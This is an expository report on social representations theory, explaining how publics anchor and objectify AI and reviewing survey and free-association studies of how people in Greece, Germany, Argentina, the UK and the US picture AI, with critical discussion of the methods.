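# Anchoring and objectification in how publics come to understand AI risk

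## What anchoring and objectification mean

Social representations theory is a body of work in social psychology on how groups come to understand things new to them. A social representation is a set of ideas, images and values that a group shares about an object and uses to talk about it. The psychologist Serge Moscovici coined the term in France in 1961. Most of the theory's followers have been in Europe, partly because he published much of his work in French. They have used it to study popular ideas of madness, illness, food, genetic engineering and, more recently, robots and artificial intelligence (AI).

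Experts worry about AI dangers as different as weapons that select and attack targets without a human deciding each attack, and advanced AI that causes human extinction. Most people have encountered neither first-hand, but pollsters, politicians and relatives still ask for their opinion, so they form one from what they already know. Moscovici described two ways people do this. Anchoring places the unfamiliar thing in a familiar category, as when someone classes AI with weapons. Objectification (also called "objectivation") gives an abstract idea the concrete form of a picture, person or thing.

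### From psychoanalysis to robots

Moscovici wanted to know what happens to a scientific theory when laypeople take it up. Psychoanalysis in 1950s France was a good case because it was widely discussed by people who didn't practise it. Moscovici compared three groups. Communist writers presented psychoanalysis as incompatible with their own outlook and tried to discredit it. Catholic writers made limited concessions to believers who had some sympathy for it, while marking how far Church teaching let them go. Urban liberals passed it on as news, with little resistance. France therefore had at least three public understandings of psychoanalysis, each suited to the group that held it.

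Moscovici's best-known examples of both processes concern psychoanalysis. People who had never visited an analyst could anchor the treatment in something familiar by comparing it to confession, where one person also tells another in private what they would tell nobody else. People objectified the "complex", a theoretical concept, when they came to speak of it in everyday talk as something a person had, like a bad back.

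The phrase "artificial intelligence" refers to computer programs, which nobody can watch at work, so a listener who wants to follow the conversation needs a familiar category to put them in. The name suggests human intelligence, and with that category comes everything people know about minds, such as that they want things, understand each other and sometimes lie. The listener still needs a picture, and pictures are easy to find. A web search for images of AI returns human-shaped robots deep in thought and circuits laid over a human brain. Once AI looks like that, people can discuss it as they would discuss a stranger, asking whether it has feelings, or whether an armed robot would understand that a soldier with raised hands is surrendering. Another listener might class AI with household appliances, picture a robot vacuum cleaner, and ask whether it breaks down and who repairs it. Either picture,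 accurate or not, is enough for a conversation, which is most of what a representation is for.

Brondi, Pivetti and colleagues (2021), in *What do we expect from robots?*, looked for both anchoring and objectification among 422 young Italians, most of them students. Participants wrote up to five words that came to mind on hearing "robot". They then rated robots on qualities such as friendliness and safety, and said how far they thought robots have minds and where they would accept them. The words differed in three ways. Some participants grouped robots with information and communication technologies and others with electrical and mechanical devices, which is a difference in anchoring. Some wrote about ideals and others about material things, which comes close to a difference in objectification. Some also saw robots as remote from daily life, while others saw them as part of it.

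Respondents who described robots as concrete things with a place in ordinary life viewed them more favorably. They also accepted them in all areas, from dull and dirty jobs to education, care, health and emergencies. Brondi and colleagues had instead expected people who pictured robots as cold and mechanical to approve of them for repetitive work, and people who pictured them as humanlike to approve of them for care. Because all the data came from one questionnaire, the study cannot show whether picturing robots a certain way led people to like them or the reverse.

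### Numbers, attitudes and frames

This report uses "anchoring" only in Moscovici's sense, but the word has a better-known meaning in the psychology of judgement. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974 that people who had just seen a wheel of fortune stop at a high number gave higher estimates of an unrelated quantity than people who had seen it stop at a low one. Anchoring in that sense is a bias that a number causes in one person's estimate. Moscovici's anchoring concerns categories and happens largely in conversation. It is not an error in itself, because nobody can take in a new thing without comparing it to something.

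A representation also differs from an attitude. Brondi and colleagues adopt an older formulation, in which attitudes are individual responses based on collective representations. Two neighbours may share a representation of AI as a mind that will outgrow its makers but differ in attitude, with one dreading that outcome and the other looking forward to it. A poll that asked only whether they were worried would miss the representation they share.

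Framing is presenting an issue so that some aspects of it stand out, and researchers usually study it as an effect of a message on its reader. For example, an editor frames a story about AI by running it under a photograph of a missile. How readers interpret the photograph depends on what they already know and believe, and the effect may well fade by the time they read something else. A representation, by contrast, is shared by a group and outlasts any single article. The two are connected in practice, because a frame takes effect more easily when it evokes a picture people already share than when they must first learn the picture.

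### A stable core and a changeable edge

A representation can contain hundreds of ideas, some far more important than others. Jean-Claude Abric, who developed Moscovici's theory in the following decades, proposed that a few stable, widely shared elements form a central core, surrounded by a larger and more changeable periphery. *Social Representations of Hero and Everyday Hero* (Keczer, File and colleagues, 2016) explains that the core gives the representation its meaning, shapes the connections among the lesser elements and keeps the whole stable when circumstances change. Core elements are rather abstract, while peripheral elements are concrete and fit the representation to particular situations. Gradual change starts in the periphery. On Abric's account, two representations differ only if their cores contain different elements.

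Keczer and colleagues applied this idea in a Hungarian study that illustrates how much the wording of a prompt can affect people's associations. They asked one sample of about five hundred people for five words about "hero" and a second sample of about the same size for five words about "everyday hero". The hero words formed one tight network with no separate clusters. The everyday-hero words fell into five clusters and referred less to abstract qualities and more to particular occupations and social roles. Anyone who compares what people think of "AI" with what they think of "robots" or "algorithms" should expect similar differences.

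For AI, the distinction between core and periphery matters most when the news changes. Suppose a group's representation of AI has "a machine that thinks" at its core, and chatbots, driverless cars and deepfakes at its periphery. A scandal about one chatbot will add new words to the periphery but may leave the core unchanged. Researchers usually identify the core from word associations, so a researcher who collects them that month will get many new words and should hesitate before concluding that the group understands AI differently.

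### How a new technology gets its picture

Abric's scheme describes a representation at one moment. Wolfgang Wagner, Nicole Kronberger and their collaborators added an account of how a representation forms. They call this process collective symbolic coping, in which a public deals with a new and possibly threatening technology by finding words and images for it. They distinguish four stages. In the first, awareness, enough people notice the technology for the media to take it up. In the second, divergence, many images of it circulate, often fantastic ones. In the third, convergence, the public settles on the few images that seem to fit best. In the last, normalisation, the technology and its picture become part of ordinary life and stop attracting attention.

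Convergence can be very fast. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, became news in February 1997. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) reports that three or four photographs of Dolly appeared across the international press with much the same commentary. Within a day, some writers had gone from celebrating a world first to invoking Hitler. Within three days, the story had moved from cloning animals for medicine to eugenics and designer babies. Gaskell argues that such coverage leaves people with images that later become part of how they represent the science, not that the public simply absorbed the messages.

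An Austrian experiment from 2008 suggests how long the residue can last. Kronberger, Holtz and Wagner (2011, *Consequences of media information uptake and deliberation*) introduced eight groups of people who already knew each other, 49 people in all, to synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms. The groups included students, rural neighbours, and members of an environmental organisation and a family association. Almost nobody had heard of the technology, and no group could define it at the start. Participants read newspaper articles that four journalists had written from scientists' press releases, and then talked.

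The researchers found that words about genes outnumbered words about biotechnology by 17 to 1 in the press releases and by 2 to 1 in the articles. In the discussions, words about biotechnology outnumbered words about genes by 3 to 1. Every group defined synthetic biology as a branch of biotechnology, though the moderators were careful not to mention biotechnology until the group had. Every group also brought up topics such as designer babies, cloning or modified food, which none of the articles mentioned. Scientists had hoped that people would compare the new field to nanotechnology, which had a better reputation in Europe, but the groups hardly mentioned it.

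Word counts are a crude measure and 49 Austrians are a small sample, but this is about as close as anyone comes to observing anchoring directly. The groups all used the same anchor but did not all reach the same conclusion. Everyone in the environmental group thought biotechnology would make life worse, while two thirds of the students thought it would improve life. After reading and talking, people felt surer of their opinions about synthetic biology, and groups for whom the subject mattered tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The groups used the shared category to argue about the subject, but their conclusions depended in large part on their existing commitments.

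### The tomato without genes

Genetically modified (GM) food in Europe is the precedent researchers cite most often, and one survey question has come to represent the whole episode. Interviewers for the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, asked people whether it was true or false that "ordinary tomatoes do not contain genes, while genetically modified tomatoes do." The statement is false, since all tomatoes contain genes. In 1999, 35% of Europeans got it right, 35% got it wrong and 30% did not know.

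Wagner, Kronberger and their colleagues thought the wrong answer showed how people imagine genes, as well as gaps in their knowledge of biology. Someone who thinks that only the modified tomato has genes seems to picture a gene as an artificial additive that scientists put into a natural fruit and that spoils it. The anchor is contamination, and the tomato is the concrete form. In a survey cited in *The role of genetic essentialism and genetics knowledge in support for eugenics* (2021), 20% of Europeans accepted the related belief that eating modified food can change a person's own genes. Researchers called such pictures menacing images and inferred that they contributed to opposition to GM food.

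Opposition to GM food did grow while these images were circulating. Gaskell used surveys in which people judged whether each of several applications of biotechnology was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Most of those with a consistent view fell into three groups: supporters, supporters who saw a risk and accepted it, and opponents. Within this "decided public", opponents of GM food rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999, but as a share of all respondents they rose only from 20% to 24%. The two supporting groups changed more, shrinking from a combined 32% of respondents to 21%. Estimates of opposition depend a good deal on which answers are counted. Papastefanou, Springer and colleagues (2003), in *Cultural context and attitudes towards GM food*, cite the 1999 Eurobarometer for a much higher figure, with 73% of the EU population rejecting GM food.

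Other answers in the 1999 survey complicate the idea that the images caused this. The survey also put some statements about GM food to half the sample, and the table gives the percentage who agreed or strongly agreed.

| Statement about GM food | Supporters | Supporters who accept a risk | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| It threatens the natural order | 50 | 65 | 90 |
| Even if it has benefits, it is fundamentally unnatural | 57 | 67 | 92 |
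| I dread the idea of it | 31 | 41 | 84 |

Opponents were far more likely to think GM food fundamentally unnatural, but more than half of the plain supporters thought so too and still wanted to encourage it. Dread distinguishes opponents from supporters better, though it explains little because dreading the idea of GM food is so close to opposing it.

Attitudes to medicines are also hard to explain if people simply saw a foreign gene as a contaminant. The survey described these medicines as made by putting human genes into bacteria, for instance to produce insulin for diabetics. That should have repelled people more than a tomato that keeps longer, but only 13% of the decided public opposed it. The question did mention that diabetics would benefit, though, and people accepted risks for a medicine that they saw little reason to accept for a tomato. Gaskell argues that GM food lacked such usefulness.

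Many officials and scientists drew a cruder conclusion, taking the tomato question as proof that the public opposed GM foods because it misperceived the risks. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, note that this explanation was widely held. Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001), in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*, often heard officials, scientists and companies announce that 70% of the population believed ordinary tomatoes had no genes. The survey had found half that, and even wrongly adding everyone who answered "don't know" would bring the figure to only 65%.

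Marris and colleagues held 55 focus-group sessions in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom in 1998 and 1999. The participants knew little genetics, and said so, but they did not cling to false beliefs about it. They wanted to know why anyone needed genetically modified foods, who would profit, who had decided, and who would pay if something went wrong. Teaching them genetics would not have answered these questions. Better-informed people were also not reliably more favourable to the technology, and some research that Marris and colleagues cite found them more sceptical or more divided.

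The focus groups anchored GM food in BSE, or "mad cow disease", and kept returning to how governments had handled it. Participants had seen how regulators behaved then and expected them to behave that way again. Officials mistook this for confusion about the science, since BSE has nothing to do with genetic modification and the agent that causes it contains no DNA. When people mention BSE or nuclear power alongside a new technology, a researcher still has to find out whether they are comparing the hazards or the people in charge of them.

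Papastefanou and colleagues, however, compared Greece with western Germany and found that in Greece, negative beliefs mattered more than knowledge in whether people rejected GM food. Knowledge had an effect only in western Germany. Beliefs may therefore matter more in some countries than in others. But believing bad things about a food and refusing it are closely related, and a correlation between them cannot show that the belief came first.

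The tomato question is also a weak measure of the image itself, because a true-or-false question can't distinguish people who already held the image from people who guessed. Among those who answered, half said true and half said false, which is the split that random guessing would produce. Some of the 35% surely did picture a tomato as having no genes until a scientist added them, but others may never have thought about it until the interviewer read out the sentence, and then guessed.

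### Is the theory circular?

Critics including Gustav Jahoda, Jonathan Potter and Ian Litton have complained since the 1980s that claims about social representations are too vague to be proved wrong. Their most damaging objection is that explanations based on representations are circular. A researcher hears people talk a good deal about contamination when they discuss GM food, and infers that they share a representation of GM food as contaminated. The researcher then uses that representation to explain why they talk this way and why they oppose GM food, which only restates the observation. Potter and Litton found a similar circularity in the idea of a group, because researchers pick out a group in order to find its representation and then treat the shared representation as what makes it a group.

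Moscovici replied to critics that the theory's looseness was deliberate, since a young field needs room to describe things before it fixes its definitions. That may have been reasonable when the theory was twenty years old, but it is harder to accept after sixty. Wagner conceded more to the critics and arguably gave a stronger defence. He argued that what people believe about a thing and how they act towards it are parts of one representation, so researchers should ask how the group came to have both rather than treat the belief as the cause of the action.

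A third reply to the charge of circularity is that the better studies make predictions that could fail. Before the groups met, Kronberger and colleagues named the anchor they expected and a rival, nanotechnology, that might have appeared instead. They counted words to find the anchor and used a separate scale to record opinions. This is enough to remove the circularity from the claim that a group understands a new thing through a particular old one. It does much less for the claim that the old thing is why they support or oppose anything, and on Wagner's account the theory should not have been making that claim.

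### Two tests for an image

People often make the causal claim about AI, though. Campaigners choose a label such as "killer robots" hoping to win support for a ban, and companies complain that science fiction has turned the public against them. Both assume that people hold a certain image of AI and that this image changes their opinions on policy. These are separate claims, and in the tomato case someone proved only half of the first before asserting the second.

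Testing the first claim means checking whether the image is present in public thought. The best evidence comes from people who bring up the image themselves. In a free-association task, respondents write down the first words that a term brings to mind; in open discussion, they choose their own comparisons, as the Austrian groups did. A closed question that supplies the image is weaker evidence because it may have introduced the idea to respondents. News coverage shows which images are available to readers, but not whether readers have adopted them.

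Finding out whether the image changes support for a measure requires another kind of study. A measure is a specific rule or action meant to reduce a risk, such as a ban, a treaty, mandatory testing or a pause. The natural method is a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly give respondents different wordings, pictures or texts and compare the answers. If people who read about "killer robots" favour a ban more often than people who read a neutral description of the same weapon, the label caused the difference. Random assignment rules out the possibility that people adopted the image because they already disliked what it depicts, which none of the GM surveys could do.

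The measure has to be named because general unease predicts so little. Europeans in 1999 who disliked GM food mostly welcomed GM medicines. Participants in the study by Marris and colleagues wanted labels on GM food partly because they feared for their own health, but also so that they could boycott the makers and authorities could trace and withdraw a product if it did harm. A person can support a rule without sharing its advocates' picture, or share the picture and think the rule useless.

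An image can pass either test and fail the other. A striking picture that respondents would never have thought of themselves can still shift their answers for the length of a questionnaire. The opposite result is harder to interpret. If most people already picture a killer robot when they hear of an autonomous weapon, respondents in the control group, who see neutral wording, will picture it too, and the experiment will find little or no difference between the groups. That would show that the label adds nothing to what people already have in mind, but not how they would judge the weapon if they had never seen the film.

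## Which words Greek students connect with AI

Gerakopoulou and Christakis (2025), in *A structural approach of the AI social representations*, gave a free-association task to 249 undergraduates from all six university departments of media and communication in Greece. The students wrote the first three to five words that the term "artificial intelligence" brought to mind, and then a few more words about each answer. They gave 1,022 words in response to the term, about four each. "ChatGPT" was among the common answers, so the students must have done the task after its release in November 2022.

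The two researchers sorted the words separately, compared their schemes and settled on six categories. A third researcher then sorted a sample of the words into the same categories and agreed with the first two nearly 90% of the time.

| Category | Typical words | Number of words | Share of all words | Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | computer, algorithm, ChatGPT | 338 | 33.1% | 3.64 |
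| Future | progress, innovation, the unknown | 190 | 18.6% | 3.27 |
| Uses | speed, help, medicine | 178 | 17.4% | 2.94 |
| Robot | robot, humanoid, science fiction | 141 | 13.8% | 3.94 |
| Threats | job loss, control, war | 113 | 11.1% | 2.75 |
| Human | mind, emotions, imagination | 62 | 6.1% | 3.06 |

The "Threats" category ranges from unemployment and misinformation to terrorism, death and the survival of humanity. Gerakopoulou and Christakis give no separate count for any of these, so their figures can't show how many students thought of human extinction or weapons.

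### From word lists to a core

The rank score measures how early the words in a category came to mind. A word gets 5 points if the student wrote it first, 4 if second, and so on down to 1 if fifth. The category's score is the average number of points per word. For example, if students wrote four of a category's ten words first, three second and three fifth, its score would be (4 × 5 + 3 × 4 + 3 × 1) ÷ 10, or 3.5.

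Subtracting a score from 6 gives the average place on the list. Of the six categories, robot words had the earliest average place (2.06) and threat words the latest (3.25), a difference of only about 1.2 places.

Researchers who follow Abric look for the central core among words that people mention both often and early. The usual method, which Pierre Vergès devised in the early 1990s, sorts words into four zones by comparing them with the average frequency and the average rank. Here the average frequency is 170.3 words (1,022 divided by six) and the average rank score is 3.27. "Technology" and "future" are at or above both averages and form the core, while "threats" and "human" are below both and belong to the periphery. The other two zones are ambiguous, and Gerakopoulou and Christakis call them grey areas. One contains "uses", which students mentioned often but late, and the other contains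 "robot", which they mentioned early but less often.

Robot words have the highest rank score, 3.94, so students who thought of robots tended to do so early. But there were only 141 of these words, so even if each came from a different student, 108 of the 249 students (43%) wrote none among their first few words.

By the same arithmetic, at least 136 students, more than half, wrote no threat word. Those who did tended to write it late, but it may still have mattered to them, since a person may well note what kind of thing AI is before what is frightening about it. Some researchers therefore ask people to rank their own words by importance afterwards. Dany, Urdapilleta and Lo Monaco compare this method with using the order of writing in *Free associations and social representations*. The choice of method can change which elements come out as central. The Greek study used order alone, so a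 student who wrote "robot" first and "unemployment" last gave robots five times as many points, regardless of which mattered more to the student.

Gerakopoulou and Christakis's abstract differs from their results. It puts "threats" and "uses" in the periphery, and "robot" and "human" in the grey area. The numbers support the results, because "uses" has more words than average, so it can't be low on both word count and score, and "human" has few words and a low score. Both versions have the same core and put "threats" in the periphery.

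### How much depends on the researchers' choices

"Future" only just makes it into that core. Its score is 3.27, and the rank threshold, which is the plain mean of the six category scores, is 3.267 before rounding. The plain mean gives the 62 words in the "human" category as much influence as the 338 in "technology". Weighting each category by its number of words raises the average to about 3.36, which moves "future" to the frequent but late categories with "uses" and leaves only "technology" in the core.

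Future scores below the average for all words, and this doesn't depend on rounding in the published scores or on the scores of the other categories. If every student followed the instruction to write three to five words, the 249 students wrote 747 words in the first three places, worth 2,988 points. The remaining 275 words were fourth or fifth words. Since nobody writes a fifth word without a fourth, between 138 and 249 of them were fourth words. The total is therefore between 3,401 and 3,512 points, which puts the average for all words between 3.33 and 3.44, and Future is below that range.

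Gerakopoulou and Christakis base much of their interpretation on "future" being in the core. They say students see AI as a one-way movement forward that is larger than any of them. The students' explanations do contain this idea, and 190 words is a large number. But the claim that the idea belongs to the stable core of the representation, while the uses of AI do not, depends on which of two ways of averaging is used.

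The choice of categories matters even more than the average, and it can change the core without any change in the students' answers. The researchers counted "robotics" as technology, although "robot" has its own category. The robot category needed only 30 more words to pass the frequency cutoff, so moving the robotics answers there might have put it in the core. Merging robot with human, which would be reasonable for a study of humanlike machines, would give a category of 203 words. With five categories, the average would rise to 204.4, so the merged category would narrowly miss the core and future would fall out of it. Splitting technology into three categories, such as machines, software and companies, would lower the average to 127.75, and robot would enter the core with no extra words.

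Specialists recognise this weakness. Lo Monaco, Piermattéo et al. (2017), in *Methods for Studying the Structure of Social Representations*, discuss problems with the cutoff points between core and periphery and with the grouping of words. Becerra, Mezzadra et al. (2025), in *Representaciones sociales de la inteligencia artificial*, used the same technique in Argentina and agree with earlier critics that it is a convention for presenting data, with no test of statistical significance. They merged close variants such as "robotics" and "robot" but otherwise counted each word separately. The average word came up only two or three times, so "robot" easily passed the frequency cutoff and landed in the core. Whether the robot counts as central to how people think of AI can therefore depend on whether the researcher uses six large categories or several hundred small ones.

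The third researcher's agreement shows that another person can apply the categories, but the students might have divided the words differently. Gerakopoulou and Christakis classified "cloning" as a threat and "neural networks" as a human quality, though someone else could defend putting both under technology.

The 249 students are also a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to reach. The researchers or their associates went to the six departments and asked students before or after class. Such a sample can show that certain images come readily to some members of a group, but not what share of Greeks, or even of Greek media students, has them, because students who skip lectures or decline questionnaires may think differently. The setting may also have affected the answers. Gerakopoulou and Christakis expected technology to be central to the answers of people who study digital media.

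The researchers chose these students because they expected them to help shape how other Greeks see AI. That is a reason to study them, but it doesn't make them typical of Greeks in general. *Mapping Mental Representations With Free Associations*, by Aeschbach, Mata and Wulff (2025), recommends free association mainly for comparing groups, but the Greek study has only one group.

Their main conclusion is that the robot serves both as an anchor for AI and, by giving it a body, as an objectification. Some of the students' explanations fit this well. One wrote that the robot embodies the physical dimension of AI, another described metal that comes to life, and a third something like a superhuman. The conclusion is persuasive for the students who wrote "robot". For the group as a whole, however, computers, programs and other technology were a more common anchor, with more than twice as many words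 about them as about robots.

### Robots before and after ChatGPT

People also mentioned robots in earlier surveys, in proportions that varied with the question. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom and weighted the answers to represent the population. Before giving any definition of AI, they asked those who had heard of it how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% described computers doing things such as learning or deciding, and 25% mentioned robots. Only 14 mentioned fiction, two of whom named *The Terminator*.

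Cave and colleagues considered "robots" a less accurate description of AI, because many robots aren't very intelligent and AI doesn't need a body. They feared that picturing AI with a body might lead the public to worry about gun-toting killer robots instead of biased algorithms. Their survey measured only whether people held this image, so it didn't test that effect.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave a recognition test to 2,000 people in the United States. They report it in *General attitudes toward AI* (2019), from the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Each participant saw ten technologies and one randomly chosen term (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics), and ticked the technologies they thought used it. All ten used AI or machine learning.

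Among people who saw the term "AI", most ticked technologies that move or talk: social robots (64%), virtual assistants such as Siri (63%), driverless vehicles (56%), smart speakers (55%) and drones that fly without a human controller (54%). Most did not tick software that uses AI out of sight, such as Google Search, Google Translate, photo tagging on Facebook, or recommendations from Netflix and Amazon.

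Some of the missing ticks came from carelessness. Only 62% of the people asked about robotics ticked social robots, although the name included the word "robots", and Zhang and Dafoe found that people who seemed inattentive, judging by their response times, ticked fewer items. But carelessness should lower the figures for all ten technologies, so it doesn't easily explain why the figure for search engines was so much lower than the one for robots. Zhang and Dafoe also mention the "AI effect", the tendency to stop calling something AI once it is commonplace. That would explain the figure for Google Search but not the one for Siri, which was also common by then.

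Chatbots have since given people another way to picture AI. *Free word association analysis of students' perception of artificial intelligence* (Henrich et al., 2025) reports what 836 German school students wrote when asked for three things they associated with AI. The first 526 students answered between September 2021 and January 2022, and the other 310 in May and June 2023. The share who wrote "robot" fell from 55% in the first group to 41% in the second, and 39% of the second group wrote "ChatGPT". Words about the future became half as common. The second group was on average almost two years younger, so ChatGPT may not explain the whole difference.

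In Argentina, Becerra and colleagues compared 259 university students and graduates in 2021 with 202 in 2024. "Robot" was the most common word in 2021, with 108 mentions. By 2024 "technology" had overtaken it with 51 mentions, and "ChatGPT" ranked ninth. The researchers see a move from a humanlike picture of AI towards a more practical one. Here too, they surveyed different people each time, recruiting them through social media, and the 2021 form let participants enter more than five words.

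"Robot" became less common in both countries but was still the first or second most common word. The most frequent pair in the second German group was "robot" and "ChatGPT", which 17% of the students wrote together. Results were similar in an August 2023 YouGov poll that asked Americans to choose from ten options what they first associated with AI. In that poll, 20% chose robotic automation and 13% chose text generators, with people over 45 more likely to choose robotics and younger adults more likely to choose text. Robots were less common in *From tools to thieves* (2025), where they made up 8% of the metaphors Americans gave for AI.

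The Greek study has no earlier round to compare with. Its robot category made up 13.8% of all words, and in the second German group the single word "robot" made up 13.5%. Despite these similar shares, robot ranked first in Germany and fourth out of six in Greece, which is another reason to compare shares rather than zones.

### How often danger comes up unprompted

Words about threats made up 11% of the Greek students' answers. Negative words such as "danger" and "fear" made up only 3.3% of the German answers, though they became about twice as common after ChatGPT came out. In Argentina, "fear" and "danger" were the fourteenth and fifteenth most common words in 2024, but neither was on the list of common words in 2021. All of these participants were current or former school or university students. Becerra and colleagues report that other researchers asked a representative sample of 1,117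 Chileans for the first thing that came to mind and classed 36% of the answers as negative. The general public may therefore think of danger more readily than students do, unless Chileans are unusual or the researchers were quicker to class answers as negative.

Counting threatening words can also miss unease. In the Argentine survey of 2021, people rated each word they had written, and they rated "robot" less favourably than "technology". In 2024, "robot" was the most common word among people whose attitudes to AI were more negative than positive. A coder who classes "robot" as neutral would miss these negative associations. However, the link between "robot" and negative attitudes is a correlation, and people who already dislike AI may find robots the easiest example to think of.

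The British survey shows how much a prompt can change the result, because the same people answered both kinds of question. When Cave and colleagues asked for a description of AI, 7.7% expressed anxiety unprompted, some with a single word such as "creepy". The survey then presented eight statements about what AI might do. The statement that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than humans concerned 45% and excited 7%, and 30% thought it likely. The researchers had classed the statement that AI might strengthen the country's military power through smarter weapons as a hope, but it concerned 34% and excited only 17%.

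The two kinds of question measure different things, and neither figure is the true level of fear. Someone who describes AI to a friend as "a computer that learns" has answered the question and has no reason to add a worry, while someone who reads one of the eight statements has to react to it. In Chile the difference ran the other way, with 36% giving a negative first association but only 28% calling AI a threat when asked to choose between threat and opportunity.

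Neither kind of question shows whether an image changes what people want governments to do. Aeschbach and colleagues note that free associations are only weakly to moderately linked to other self-reports and to behaviour in experiments. Zhang and Dafoe came closer with a second experiment in the same American survey. They randomly assigned each respondent a statement that AI, robots, or both "require careful management". Overall, 82% agreed, and the wording made no detectable difference.

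If the word "robots" frightened people into wanting more control, agreement should have been lower when the statement mentioned only AI. But many Americans may have pictured robots when asked about AI. The statement was also mild enough to accept without fear, and agreeing with it did not commit anyone to a ban, a test or a treaty.

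## The metaphors Americans use for AI

People who compare AI to something often explain the comparison, so their metaphors are easier to interpret than the single words from a free-association task. Someone who writes "robot" in such a task could be thinking of the Terminator or a vacuum cleaner. Metaphor is also one form objectification can take, according to *Theory and method of social representations* (Wagner, Duveen and colleagues, 1999).

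*From tools to thieves* draws on more than 12,000 metaphors for AI that Myra Cheng and five colleagues collected from Americans. The researchers surveyed about a thousand people a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. Participants first gave a metaphor in their own words, often in the form "AI is like a … because …". They then said how much they trusted AI and how willing they would be to rely on it.

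The sample was younger and better educated than Americans in general, although Cheng and colleagues describe it as nationally representative. People aged 65 or over never made up more than 3% of a monthly round, compared with about a fifth of American adults, and two thirds of participants had at least a bachelor's degree. The published shares match the raw counts, so they are not adjusted for these differences.

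### Twenty groups of metaphors

Some participants may have had a chatbot write their answer, so the researchers asked ChatGPT versions of the question 100 times and dropped any answer that closely resembled one of its replies. Software then grouped the remaining answers by similarity of meaning, and the researchers read and recoded the groups by hand until they had twenty.

| AI is like … | Share of answers | Trend over the period |
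|---|---|---|
| a tool, such as a calculator or hammer | 10% | reported inconsistently |
| a brain | 10% | no clear trend |
| a search engine | 9% | fell |
| an assistant | 8% | rose |
| a robot | 8% | rose |
| a computer | 7% | fell |
| a library or encyclopedia | 5% | reported inconsistently |
| a force that will shape the future | 5% | no clear trend |
| a genie, wizard or fortune teller | 4% | no clear trend |
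| a mirror | 4% | reported inconsistently |
| a child | 4% | rose |
| a synthesizer that combines materials, as a painter does | 3% | fell |
| a teacher | 3% | rose |
| a friend | 2% | rose |
| a plant or other growing lifeform | 2% | no clear trend |
| an animal, such as a dog | 2% | no clear trend |
| an unexplored realm, such as the ocean | 2% | no clear trend |
| a god | 1% | rose |
| a character from folklore | 1% | no clear trend |
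| a thief | 0.5% | no clear trend |

The paper is inconsistent about three of the trends. It gives "tool" a correlation with time of 0.91 but marks it as not significant, and with 12 monthly rounds these can't both be right. Its table and text also differ on whether "mirror" rose or fell, and on whether "library" rose significantly.

Most of these comparisons are benign. "Thief" is the only group with an accusatory name, and it contains just 57 answers. That count understates how often people mentioned something threatening, because the groups are based on what people compared AI to, not whether they liked it. The animal group includes a tame wolf that could be dangerous, and the robot group includes the Terminator. One person in the future group expected AI mostly to help companies violate data security. The teacher group includes a comparison to a relative who wrongly believes they know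 everything. None of the twenty groups is for weapons, and there is no separate count of answers about killing or extinction.

### Scoring warmth, competence and human likeness

To compare such different answers, Cheng and colleagues gave each one three scores. They scored human likeness by using a language model to compare the probability of the sentence with a human pronoun and with "it". For "AI is a teacher", the score is the logarithm of the probability of "He is a teacher" divided by the probability of "It is a teacher". They counted a metaphor as humanlike if its score was above zero, which means the human version was more likely.

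Warmth and competence are the two qualities on which psychologists most often find that people judge one another. To score them, the researchers used software that turns any text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. They averaged the embeddings of words that earlier studies had tied to warmth, did the same for words tied to coldness, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction running from cold to warm:

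warmth axis = average of warm words − average of cold words

warmth score = cosine of the angle between the answer's embedding and the axis

The score can range from −1 to 1. Competence works the same way, with its own lists of words.

These scores reflect a participant's wording, and only indirectly what the participant believed. "Animal" ranks fourth of the twenty groups for human likeness, ahead of "child" and "assistant", presumably because people call a dog "he". One answer scored as warm although it compared AI to a dog that can be gentle and loving but may suddenly bite.

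Every group had positive average warmth and competence, except "thief", which was slightly cold. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Americans generally see AI as warm and competent. But the group averages for warmth lie between about −0.05 and 0.15, and zero is the point where the two word lists balance. Without scores for metaphors about another technology, such as cars or the internet, it is hard to know whether 0.1 reflects a warm opinion or is the usual result when people describe something useful.

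### More humanlike over the year

The share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34% over the 12 months. Average warmth rose by 41%, which is only a few hundredths of a point on the scale, and average competence fell by 8%. People increasingly compared AI to assistants, teachers and friends, and less often to computers and search engines. The change is plausible because many Americans first used a chatbot that answers in full sentences during those months. The Argentine surveys showed the opposite trend, but they started before ChatGPT existed and the American survey started afterward, so the findings don't necessarily conflict.

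Each monthly sample consisted of different people, and the share who were white fell from 74% in the first round to 63% in the last. Non-white participants were more likely to give humanlike metaphors throughout the survey, but this shift can account for only a small part of the rise. For it to produce a 34% increase alone, non-white participants would have had to be more than ten times as likely as white ones to give a humanlike metaphor.

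The groups differed in other ways too:

- **Gender.** Women and non-binary people more often compared AI to a robot or a genie, and men to a teacher, a search engine or a computer. Men's metaphors were warmer and more competent but less humanlike, and men trusted AI more.
- **Ethnicity.** Non-white participants more often chose a genie or a god, and white participants a search engine. Non-white participants' metaphors scored higher on all three qualities, and they trusted AI more.
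- **Age.** People over about 38 more often chose a friend. Younger adults more often chose a search engine, a genie, a mirror, an animal or a child. The older group's metaphors were more humanlike but less competent, and they trusted AI more.

Women gave more humanlike metaphors than men and trusted AI less, while non-white and older participants gave more humanlike metaphors and trusted it more. Humanlike metaphors were therefore not consistently linked to trust or distrust, perhaps because people can be good or bad to deal with. The age result surprised the researchers, since earlier work had found less trust among older people. Few participants were over 65, so the result mostly compares people in their twenties and thirties with people in middle age.

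### Metaphors and trust

The trust score averages three ratings, from 1 to 5, of whether AI will be accurate, good for most people, and safe and secure. The willingness score averages five ratings, from 1 to 7, including how willing people are to rely on AI's information, depend on its decisions and share feelings with it. Cheng and colleagues used regression, which estimates how an outcome differs with one factor while holding the others constant.

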